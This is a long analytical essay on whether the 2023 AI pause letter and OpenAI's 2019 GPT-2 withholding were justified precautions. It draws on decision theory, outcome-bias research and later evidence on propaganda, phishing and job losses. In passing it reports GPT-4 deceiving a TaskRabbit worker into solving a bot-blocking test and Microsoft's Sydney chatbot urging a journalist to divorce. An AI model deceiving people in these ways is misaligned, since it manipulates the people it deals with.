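The four questions are similarly hard to test. The Institute asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually" outnumber and replace them, and those words leave both the likelihood and the date open. It also asked whether to automate away "all the jobs". A proof that machines could never do certain jobs would have made this question pointless, but nobody had one in 2023.

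### Claims about AI in March 2023

The Institute's claims about the present were easier to check because the evidence already existed when it published them. To support the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive at general tasks, it cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of the model by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The claim was true if "general tasks" means sitting exams, but not if it means doing a lawyer's job, which GPT-4 could not do. Marcus himself told the senators that such models were "something we already know to be unreliable". The word "becoming" also makes the claim harder to refute, because it commits the Institute only to a trend. Later models have made that trend hard to dispute, but they are not evidence of how good GPT-4 was.

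The race between the labs is better documented. When Microsoft launched a search engine built on OpenAI's technology in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's signatories, reported that Google had declared a "Code Red" and introduced a faster review process for releases. Whether the race was out of control depends on what that means. If it means that companies released models without testing them, Altman had a fair reply, because OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it. But his reply doesn't address the view of the physicist Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, who believed that no company could stop the race alone.

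The claim that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the models was false if read literally, and the Institute had cited the evidence against it. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. These predictions covered some overall scores but not every ability or failure.

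It would have been safer to claim only that developers often could not explain what their models did or stop them from misbehaving. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Russell asked Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed its own goals and was acting on them, and that Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Around the same time, Microsoft's new chatbot, known as Sydney, advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus testified that he would have temporarily withdrawn it if he had been running Microsoft, and that Microsoft's failure to do so persuaded him to work on policy.

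An early version of the letter falsely claimed that GPT-5 was already in training. At an event at MIT on 13 April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training it and would not "for some time". Digital Trends reported that he also called the letter "sort of silly" in that sense. The Institute had removed the claim by then. The mistake slightly weakened the case for urgency, but it concerned what one company was doing that month, not a future harm.

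### The one flat forecast

Near the end of the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed what governments and developers should build together, including new regulators, a system of audits and public funding for safety research. The last item was institutions able to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI "will cause". The word "will" makes this a prediction, though one made in passing. Everywhere else the Institute wrote that AI "can" pose risks or "might" replace people.

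Like the unicorn claim, the prediction can't be refuted, because it has no date. It also lacks a measure, so two economists could look at the same rise in unemployment and disagree about whether it was dramatic or whether AI had caused it. A testable version would be, for instance, that AI will have pushed unemployment in the United States above 10% by the end of 2030, in the judgement of a named panel. The evidence the Institute cited would not have supplied a date either. In one of its twelve sources, a study of which jobs language models could affect, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues expressly made no prediction about how soon employers would adopt the models.

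The forecast also doesn't depend on the six-month pause. The Institute wanted institutions to cope with the disruptions, which suggests that it expected them either way. A critic therefore can't treat the forecast as a prediction of what would happen if the labs refused to pause.

The Institute did not write in the letter that disaster would follow if there was no pause by September 2023. Six months was the minimum length of the pause, not a deadline for harm. The nearest thing to a date is a pun in the last line, where the Institute hoped for "a long AI summer" instead of a rush "unprepared into a fall". It would be unreasonable to read the pun as a schedule, even though six months from 22 March is the end of summer.

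The Future of Life Institute did not act as though a deadline had passed, either. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for licences and audits, but did not announce a disaster or explain why none had happened. Marcus complained in the same document that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came closest to setting a deadline, but he hedged it with "might", writing that without action "within a few years we might lose control of our planet".

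In an interview with Semafor that week, Tegmark cited a prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any task, would arrive in 2026 (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He added that he did not know when it would come. That prediction could be proved wrong, but it isn't in the letter, and it concerns what machines will be able to do, not a catastrophe. The Institute had been more tentative in its FAQ, where it assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, but then wrote, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

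### What the signatories expected

A signature on the pause letter does not show which of its sentences the signer believed. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, studied this question for a course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and conducted 21 interviews, mostly in late April and early May.

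Almost none of these signatories had much hope for a six-month pause, and a few didn't think it was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. These signatories wanted labs to be more careful, regulators to act or the public to pay attention, and most of them worried about more immediate problems. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried about fake kidnappers who would clone a relative's voice to demand a ransom.

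James Koppel, a programming researcher, did fear extinction. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. By that reasoning, someone could sign the letter while believing humanity had a 99% chance of surviving, so survival would hardly be evidence that they were wrong.

The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Those who did were all early signatories, many of them academics, and may have differed from the tens of thousands who signed later. Some may also have played down their fears after the letter was ridiculed. But the interviews took place more than four months before the six months ended, so the people who denied expecting a catastrophe were not making excuses for a failed prediction.

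Two of the letter's most prominent backers said they had not expected the immediate pause it called for. Elon Musk told a conference in June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told Semafor in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly aimed to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

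Both men said this after the labs had ignored them, when it was convenient to claim they had expected it. In March, the Institute had described its "central hope" as a pause in which the competing companies would agree on how to proceed more safely. The letter failed by that measure but did well by the aim Tegmark described in September. The Guardian (2023) reported that he considered the letter a success, citing the Senate hearings and a planned summit on AI safety in Britain. The lack of a pause did not refute any forecast by Musk or Tegmark, since neither the letter nor the FAQ contains a prediction that labs would comply. Marcus also told the Senate in May that he did not think a pause was realistic.

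### What the labs did between March and September

OpenAI came closest to doing what the Institute asked, though it didn't agree to do so. Altman told the senators on 16 May, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and said OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. If it kept to those plans, it trained no successor to GPT-4 between the letter's publication and mid-November, nearly two months longer than the Institute had asked. But OpenAI set this timetable itself, and nobody outside the company could verify it. Altman rejected a "calendar clock pause". He thought labs should stop when a model failed a safety test or did something they didn't understand, and he saw no such reason yet.

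Altman's answer also counts against the Institute's claim in the FAQ that the labs themselves would like a pause and that only competition kept them from one. Tegmark told the Guardian that many corporate leaders had told him this in private. Altman may have felt the same pressure, but he told the Senate that he saw no danger in training the next model.

On 10 May Google (2023) announced that Gemini, its "next-generation foundation model", was "still in training". The announcement didn't compare Gemini with GPT-4, but in December Google published test results in which the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most of the standard benchmarks reported. So during the Institute's proposed pause, at least one lab was very probably training the kind of system the pause was meant to stop.

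Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called pausing "sort of a collective action problem", in which nobody can gain much by stopping alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, also rejected the pause because the research would continue in China. The Institute argued in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". The labs never paused, so this prediction was not tested.

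A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, for the Institute, that the companies had not paused and "if anything" had sped up, spending vast sums on equipment to train larger models. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec in April 2023 that it had given companies some cover for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, but acknowledged that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Unlike Reiner, Aguirre had a year's evidence, but investment might have grown even faster without the letter.

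The Institute did not predict a disaster by September, and the absence of one is also weak evidence against its warning. It wanted to stop the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, and no lab released a system clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months were over. The public was using GPT-4 and weaker models, which the Institute had not asked anyone to withdraw.

### Critics who thought it named the wrong risks

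Many of the critics in 2023 also thought AI was dangerous, but disagreed about how. On 29 March the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were serious subjects, but argued that the Institute had picked a speculative version of each and neglected the version that was already hurting people. For example, they worried less about deliberate propaganda than about people trusting chatbots that got things wrong.

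The Institute's twelve sources included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four did not welcome the citation and replied that the harms of AI were already present and came from the people and companies that used it. In comments quoted by The Stack, Bender, a linguist, listed the risks as the concentration of power in a few people's hands, oppression, damage to the supply of information and wasted energy. She argued that the risk had never been AI that was too powerful.

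Fortune (2023) later described one of the heaviest criticisms of the letter as being that it drew attention to possible long-term risks and away from immediate ones such as propaganda and bias. This criticism is half right. The letter's first question was about propaganda and its second was about jobs, but the letter contains nothing about bias or discrimination, which researchers had already documented.

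The Institute replied in its FAQ that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". That answers the criticism that it was indifferent to present harms, but not the criticism that the letter drew attention away from them, since a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on one danger has less time for another. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that the two camps agreed more than they seemed to. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told them, and added that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger".

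Bender and her colleagues thought the dangers were already present and that the Institute had named the wrong ones. That criticism differs from accusing the Institute of crying wolf, which would mean there was no danger at all. If they were right, people had reason to act sooner, on different problems, and an uneventful September would neither have supported their case nor refuted the Institute's.

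Some critics came closer to alleging a false alarm. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, they accused the signatories of hype, that is, of exaggerating what current language models could do. This was a factual dispute, and if GPT-4 was much less capable than the Institute claimed, there was less reason to hurry. The Institute replied in its FAQ that malicious people could misuse AI whatever it was called, and gave two examples. In 2022 researchers had shown that a program for designing medicines could design chemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could, when prompted, trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out of websites. These examples are good evidence that people could misuse such systems, but they don't show that AI was competitive with people at general tasks. The medicine program was also not a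 language model, so a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected it.

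## Why acting on a risk is not forecasting that harm will happen

People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down, and James Koppel signed the pause letter for a similar reason. But to judge whether a particular precaution is worth taking, people also need to know how much of the danger it would remove and what they would give up for it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of harm, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and r the share of the loss the precaution would remove.

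Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, meaning the average loss over many similar cases. With it, people pay C whatever happens and still face the part of the loss that the precaution doesn't remove, so the expected total is

C + p × (1 − r) × L.

The precaution is worth taking if this total is smaller than p × L, which is true when

p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by rL gives p > C/(rL). The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the chance of harm above which the precaution is worth taking.

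Suppose a precaution costs $2 and would halve a possible loss of $100. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the true chance is 10%, people should take the precaution even though they don't expect the loss to happen.

Suppose they face a hundred separate risks like this one and take the precaution every time, at a total cost of 200. Harm occurs about ten times, and the precaution saves 50 each time, or about 500 in all, so they come out about 300 ahead. Yet in about ninety cases no harm occurs, and a critic who looks at any one of those can truthfully say that nothing happened.

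Judging precautions by their outcomes can also make unjustified ones look justified. At a true risk of 3%, the same hundred precautions cost 200 and save only about 150, so they are not worth taking. But harm still occurs in about three of the hundred cases, and in each of those the people who insisted on the precaution will look wise.

Meteorologists call the basic version of this rule the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. The model assumes that protection is complete (r = 1), so the threshold is C/L. The paper lists researchers' estimates of this ratio for real decisions, including 2–5% for orchard owners and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A road authority with that ratio should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight, even though no ice will form on most nights when the chance is only just above that.

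*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable. It assumes that answering the boy's cry takes six villagers an hour at $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Answering costs $60 and a wolf would cause a $600 loss, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. He would then be doing his job properly even if as many as 90% of his warnings were "false", but the villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three.

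The villagers' impatience matters because a warning that people ignore protects nobody. Roulston and Smith therefore assume that fewer people respond as false alarms become more common. In a simple version of their model, the best probability threshold for a cheap precaution rose to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. Raising the threshold helped much less when high-probability forecasts were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, reducing expected costs by less than 5%. So a critic of OpenAI or the pause letter can fairly count lost credibility as part of C, but that does not mean people should warn only of harms they consider likely.

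The basic rule also assumes that people can afford to lose sometimes. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) described it as the way to minimize expenses over a long run of decisions, but noted that a business with little capital may want to protect itself more often, because a few losses close together could ruin it. People who could not recover from a loss therefore have a reason to act below the ordinary threshold.

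### GPT-2 and the value of waiting to learn

In February 2019, OpenAI could publish GPT-2 at once, keep it secret forever, or wait, learn more and then decide. The following figures are invented to show why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose releasing the model brings a benefit of 5, but there is a 10% chance that release also causes harm of 100. Suppose also that running a test means a loss of 1 but would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful.

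| Choice | If the model is harmless (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 5 | 5 − 100 = −95 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, release only if harmless | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 | 3.5 |

Testing first is clearly the best choice, even though there is a 90% chance that OpenAI will find nothing, release the model and face complaints about a needless scare.

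OpenAI would not have needed to know the 10% figure precisely. With the other numbers unchanged, testing first is better than both alternatives at any risk between about 1% and 80%. Someone who is very unsure of the danger can still be confident that a test is worth running.

Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible step "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published it separately in 1974. Its example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing the forest rules out preserving it later, while preserving it leaves both choices open. If the government may soon learn how valuable the forest's species are, it should demand more from the farming project than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. Publishing a model's weights resembles clearing the forest, because OpenAI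 could not recall copies that people had downloaded. If it withheld the weights, it could still release them at any time.

But the OECD adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. The test in the table never fails, whereas OpenAI relied heavily on watching forums, which would probably have missed a skilled abuser. If a test misses half of all harmful models, testing first has an expected value of −1.25, which is worse than never releasing. With these figures, the test must catch at least 63% of harmful models to be worth running.

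The result must also be able to change the decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, observes that a pilot project has value only because it changes what the company can do when it makes the later decision. OpenAI partly met this condition, because evidence of misuse could still have changed its plan for the full model. But it could keep that choice open only while other groups held back, and further waiting protected much less once the Brown students had published their copy.

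### How much harm a delay would prevent

That last problem concerns r, the share of the loss that a precaution removes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency might steal the weights or build its own version, but a volunteer who maintains security software probably can't. In Commey's baseline, withholding leaves defenders further behind, because well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take about 1.43 years. By his formula, an attacker has a 38% chance of having a substitute within six months and an 85% chance within two years, compared with 30% and 75% for a defender.

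Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything, because casual abusers usually have no substitute for the model. Release gives them almost its full benefit, and nobody can undo it. For GPT-2, this suggests that r was fairly high for amateurs and low for governments. If the most likely abuser was a foreign government, as Jeremy Howard thought, withholding the model was a weaker precaution than it seemed.

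The case for the pause letter depends even more on r, the share of the possible loss that a six-month pause would remove. In this illustration, the downside of acting stays at 2 and the possible loss at 100, and only r changes.

| Share of the loss removed (r) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 100% |

In the last row, a pause would break even only if disaster were certain. Below 2%, it would not be worth doing however likely disaster was. Someone could agree with every warning in the letter and still reasonably oppose the pause. The best argument against it may be that six months would have achieved little, not that the danger was small.

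There were good reasons to think r was low. Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, so a pause might have changed very little at the best-known lab. Chips would have kept improving during a pause, and labs could have used them to make a larger jump afterward. If only the more careful labs had stopped, the others would have gained on them, and r might even have been negative.

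On the other hand, the safety rules and outside audits that the Institute wanted from the pause could have kept reducing the danger long after training resumed, so a pause that produced working audits might have had quite a high r. But the Institute did not explain why six months would be enough to create them, and the previous six months had not produced any.

Signing the letter was also a different act from pausing. A signature takes a few minutes, so someone who thought that no lab would stop, but that the letter might make regulation slightly more likely, could find signing worthwhile even if they thought harm was very unlikely. This helps explain why some people signed even though they told Struckman and Kupiec that they had little hope for a pause. Signing still had a downside if critics were right that the letter drew attention away from harms already happening.

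### Why quiet endings make caution look foolish

Most people would accept that a sensible decision can turn out badly, but they find it hard to apply this once they know the result. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on how a decision's outcome affects people's judgment of it. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that stopped him from working. His doctor decided to perform an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when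 they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

Successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher across all the matched cases. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The third experiment comes closest to the complaint about false alarms, because it also varied the outcome of the option not chosen. Forty people rated other people's decisions about gambles on a scale from 30 to −30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. His decision to gamble scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. His decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. He made the same cautious choice and received the same $200 in both cases,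 but people thought less of the choice in the second case because the gamble would have paid off.

Something similar probably happens when people look back on GPT-2. They know that OpenAI eventually published the full model and that nobody has traced a large harm to it, so the risk OpenAI declined to take in February 2019 now looks like one that would have turned out well.

The second and fourth experiments asked for similar ratings. In the second, 41 students also rated the arguments for and against each decision, and the results suggested that a bad outcome sometimes makes the arguments against a decision seem stronger. In the fourth, the outcome also biased predictions of how competent the doctor would be in future.

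The fifth study asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose for them which of two decks to draw a card from, with $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck whose mix of colors nobody knew, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested a bad deck, and less sense after a red one. But when the classmate had won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let them choose and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 less, even though that classmate had made the better decision.

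Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person read only one ending. On average, they rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

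Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. If we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect carelessness. A result can also help us estimate the odds for next time. Both points apply to OpenAI and the letter's signatories, who did not publish their estimates, so a period without the harm they warned about should lower our opinion of their warnings, though perhaps only slightly.

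### Two versions of the precautionary principle

People who defend caution often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version fits the threshold formula well because it lets people act on a probability below 100% and requires them to consider what a measure costs.

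Under the strong version, nobody should do something potentially dangerous until they have shown that it is safe. Because this rule leaves out p and C, a remote danger can block a very useful activity. Taken strictly, it is also unusable when caution has dangers of its own, because it forbids both the activity and the precaution. Nobody could have shown that withholding GPT-2 was safe, since Howard and the Brown students both argued that it left defenders worse prepared. Nor could anyone have proved that a pause would not help a more reckless developer.

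OpenAI's decision needs only the weak version to justify it. The company was unsure about the danger and took a limited, reversible step. The Institute could have defended a six-month pause in the same way. But its standard for developing powerful AI put the burden of proof on developers, which is close to the strong version.

### Could a large enough loss justify anything?

The threshold C/(rL) shrinks as L grows. If a precaution costs 2 and halves the loss, raising L from 100 to 100 million lowers the threshold from 4% to one in 25 million. It seems that anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a terrible enough disaster.

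Imagining a larger loss is not evidence that it could happen. Someone who goes from warning about fraud to warning about human extinction has to estimate the probability again, and it will usually be much lower. The precaution may also do less against the larger disaster. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months could plausibly have reduced spam, but it is hard to see how it would have reduced the risk of extinction by much. Opponents of a precaution can imagine disasters too. If a pause might let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI first, that enormous loss counts against pausing.

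These replies work well against a merely imagined danger but less well against Koppel's 1%. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a pause that removed only a thousandth of that risk would save 80,000 lives on average. If the 1% and the thousandth are sound, the formula justifies a very costly pause. But nobody can measure either number, and small errors in them change the answer completely, so the formula is mainly useful here for showing people what they disagree about.

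### Judging a decision that came without numbers

Neither OpenAI nor the Institute published a probability or an estimate of r, L or C, so readers could not check whether the danger justified the precaution.

The lack of numbers is a fair criticism of both documents, though it doesn't show that either precaution was wrong. People make good decisions every day without writing down probabilities, and rough ranges are often enough, as in the GPT-2 example. OpenAI could still have written that it put the risk above one in twenty, or that it had no idea. The pause letter's many signatories disagreed too much to share one estimate, but the Institute could have explained what it expected six months to achieve, which would not have required a probability. Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters who issue a plain warning are making hidden assumptions about other people's costs and losses. If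 they publish a probability instead, each person can compare it with their own threshold for acting.

One way to judge such a decision is by what people knew when they made it. In February 2019 OpenAI knew that GPT-2 could write passable text, but not who would misuse it. It could reverse the decision later, and the main drawback of delay was that researchers had to wait. That is a reasonable case for a short delay, and it would have been equally reasonable if a wave of fraud had followed. In March 2023 the Institute had good evidence that AI was improving quickly and that developers did not fully understand it, but much less evidence that a six-month pause would help.

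The other way is to check calibration, or whether harm follows about a tenth of the warnings that give it a 10% chance. Weather forecasters can do this because they make new forecasts every day. Even so, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that people had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast is.

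Warnings about AI are much rarer, so it could take a long time to collect the about two dozen quiet periods that would discredit a 10% forecast in the earlier example. OpenAI and the Institute could not have begun such a record with these two documents, because neither gives a probability, and nobody can check a warning's calibration without one.

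## Whether the harms the two documents named came later

By the end of 2019 OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. People have since used stronger models for every kind of misuse on OpenAI's list, and call centers have begun to lose jobs, possibly to chatbots. But a harm that came years later and through a different model is weaker evidence for a warning than it may seem.

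### Propaganda

DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation, was the first documented state-backed propaganda campaign to use a language model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. At first the operators copied stories from other outlets almost word for word and put invented journalists' names on them. On 20 September 2023 the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from that day contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover notes showed that the operators had asked the model for a cynical tone towards the US government and had used it to score stories for importance.

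After the switch the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the effect. Their figures imply at least 150 articles a day with AI, or more than 1,000 a week. For comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a team of 400, published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The comparison is a little unfair to the Agency, because DCWeekly was only rewriting existing news and had already published dozens of articles a day by copying.

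The articles also covered a wider range of subjects and were about as persuasive as before. In a survey, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim. The older set did so slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So AI seems to have let the operators produce more text without a loss of quality, though Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else in the operation had changed at the same time.

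The harm done by the extra text is harder to assess. The rewritten news probably served mostly to make the site look genuine while it spread more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The study does not show that a language model wrote that story.

For the next two years or so, the campaigns that OpenAI exposed mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five, none of which seemed to have gained meaningful reach through OpenAI's models by May of that year. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. OpenAI's *June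 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centers that had not spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI exposed two operations that were more successful. It rated a Russian one 5 and an Iranian one 4, and both were the first it had considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. The Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

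These operations support OpenAI's 2019 warning only in part, because people did much of the work. The research center's local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced most of its original material. The Iranians got their articles published by pitching them to editors, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Their batches of AI-written social media comments, which were closer to what OpenAI had imagined in 2019, drew few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI thought both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

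Even a campaign that reaches many people may not change their minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda but regards its effect on public opinion as an open question. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute of AI's role in the 2024 elections, argues that people exaggerated its impact, because persuading large numbers of voters is hard with or without AI. However, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it notices on its own services, not those run on downloaded models.

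### Impersonation, spam and phishing

OpenAI's list includes impersonation, but whether that has happened depends on what counts as impersonation. DCWeekly and the Iranians used invented journalists, which is deceptive but doesn't impersonate a real person. The Russians came closer by faking recordings of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. OpenAI found that they used ChatGPT to write scripts for recordings, but a text generator like GPT-2 could not have produced the voice.

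There is at least one later case of the kind of spam that was warned about. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network that posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. None of the comments OpenAI found had reached ten replies, likes or shares, and most had received none. The operators' prompts showed that they wanted to flood Facebook comment sections, which doesn't require anyone to reply, so the operation wasn't a complete failure. OpenAI judged that they had succeeded partially at best.

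The evidence on phishing is stronger. On 14 February 2024, five years after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI disclosed that it had closed the accounts of state-affiliated groups. The Decoder reported that the five groups, from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used the models for tasks that included writing content for phishing campaigns. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking.

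By 2026 that judgement was out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models to run phishing operations almost from start to finish. The group's AI workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, including ministries and embassies, and found that the group had stolen mail records from at least eight. The company chose its most notable cases for the report, so this one does not show what ordinary phishing looks like. But the harm was real and of a kind OpenAI had named, although in 2019 OpenAI was worried about a program that could write the messages, not run the campaign.

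### Jobs and loss of control

The signatories of the pause letter asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, but the only thing they predicted without hedging was "dramatic" disruptions. Call centers are a sensible place to look for early signs, since many chatbots are built to answer customers' questions.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which the workforce data company Revelio Labs published in October 2026, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call center jobs had tracked other office jobs until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. After that, they stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing. This comparison is better evidence that chatbots were the cause than the 5.3% drop is, because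 a general slump in office hiring would have affected both kinds of jobs. It still doesn't prove it, since something else could have hit call centers in particular.

Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reported, however, that the industry's own association in the Philippines counted 1.68 million full-time employees, about 4% more than before. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quoted the economist Torsten Slok, who thought that the technology expected to shrink the industry was "fueling its expansion". This growth and the global decline could both be real, because companies can move work from rich countries to the Philippines while employing fewer people overall. Revelio Labs found that the decline had started in high-income countries. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, found that export revenue in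 the Philippines was still rising but job growth was slowing.

Even a large fall in employment may not show whether AI caused it. Jamaica's outsourcing industry shrank by a third in two years, to about 40,000 jobs. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. If someone had predicted in 2023 that AI would destroy a third of these jobs, the number would have been right, but the cause would still be in dispute.

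The losses are serious for the workers. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, about one in nine of those who moved to other work reached the better-paid technical jobs, while half went into other service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. But most people would not call a 5.3% fall in one occupation over less than three years dramatic. It may be the start of a larger decline, since the most recent quarter had the steepest drop so far and TP, a big operator, is seeking annual savings of at least €150 million from AI and other cost cuts.

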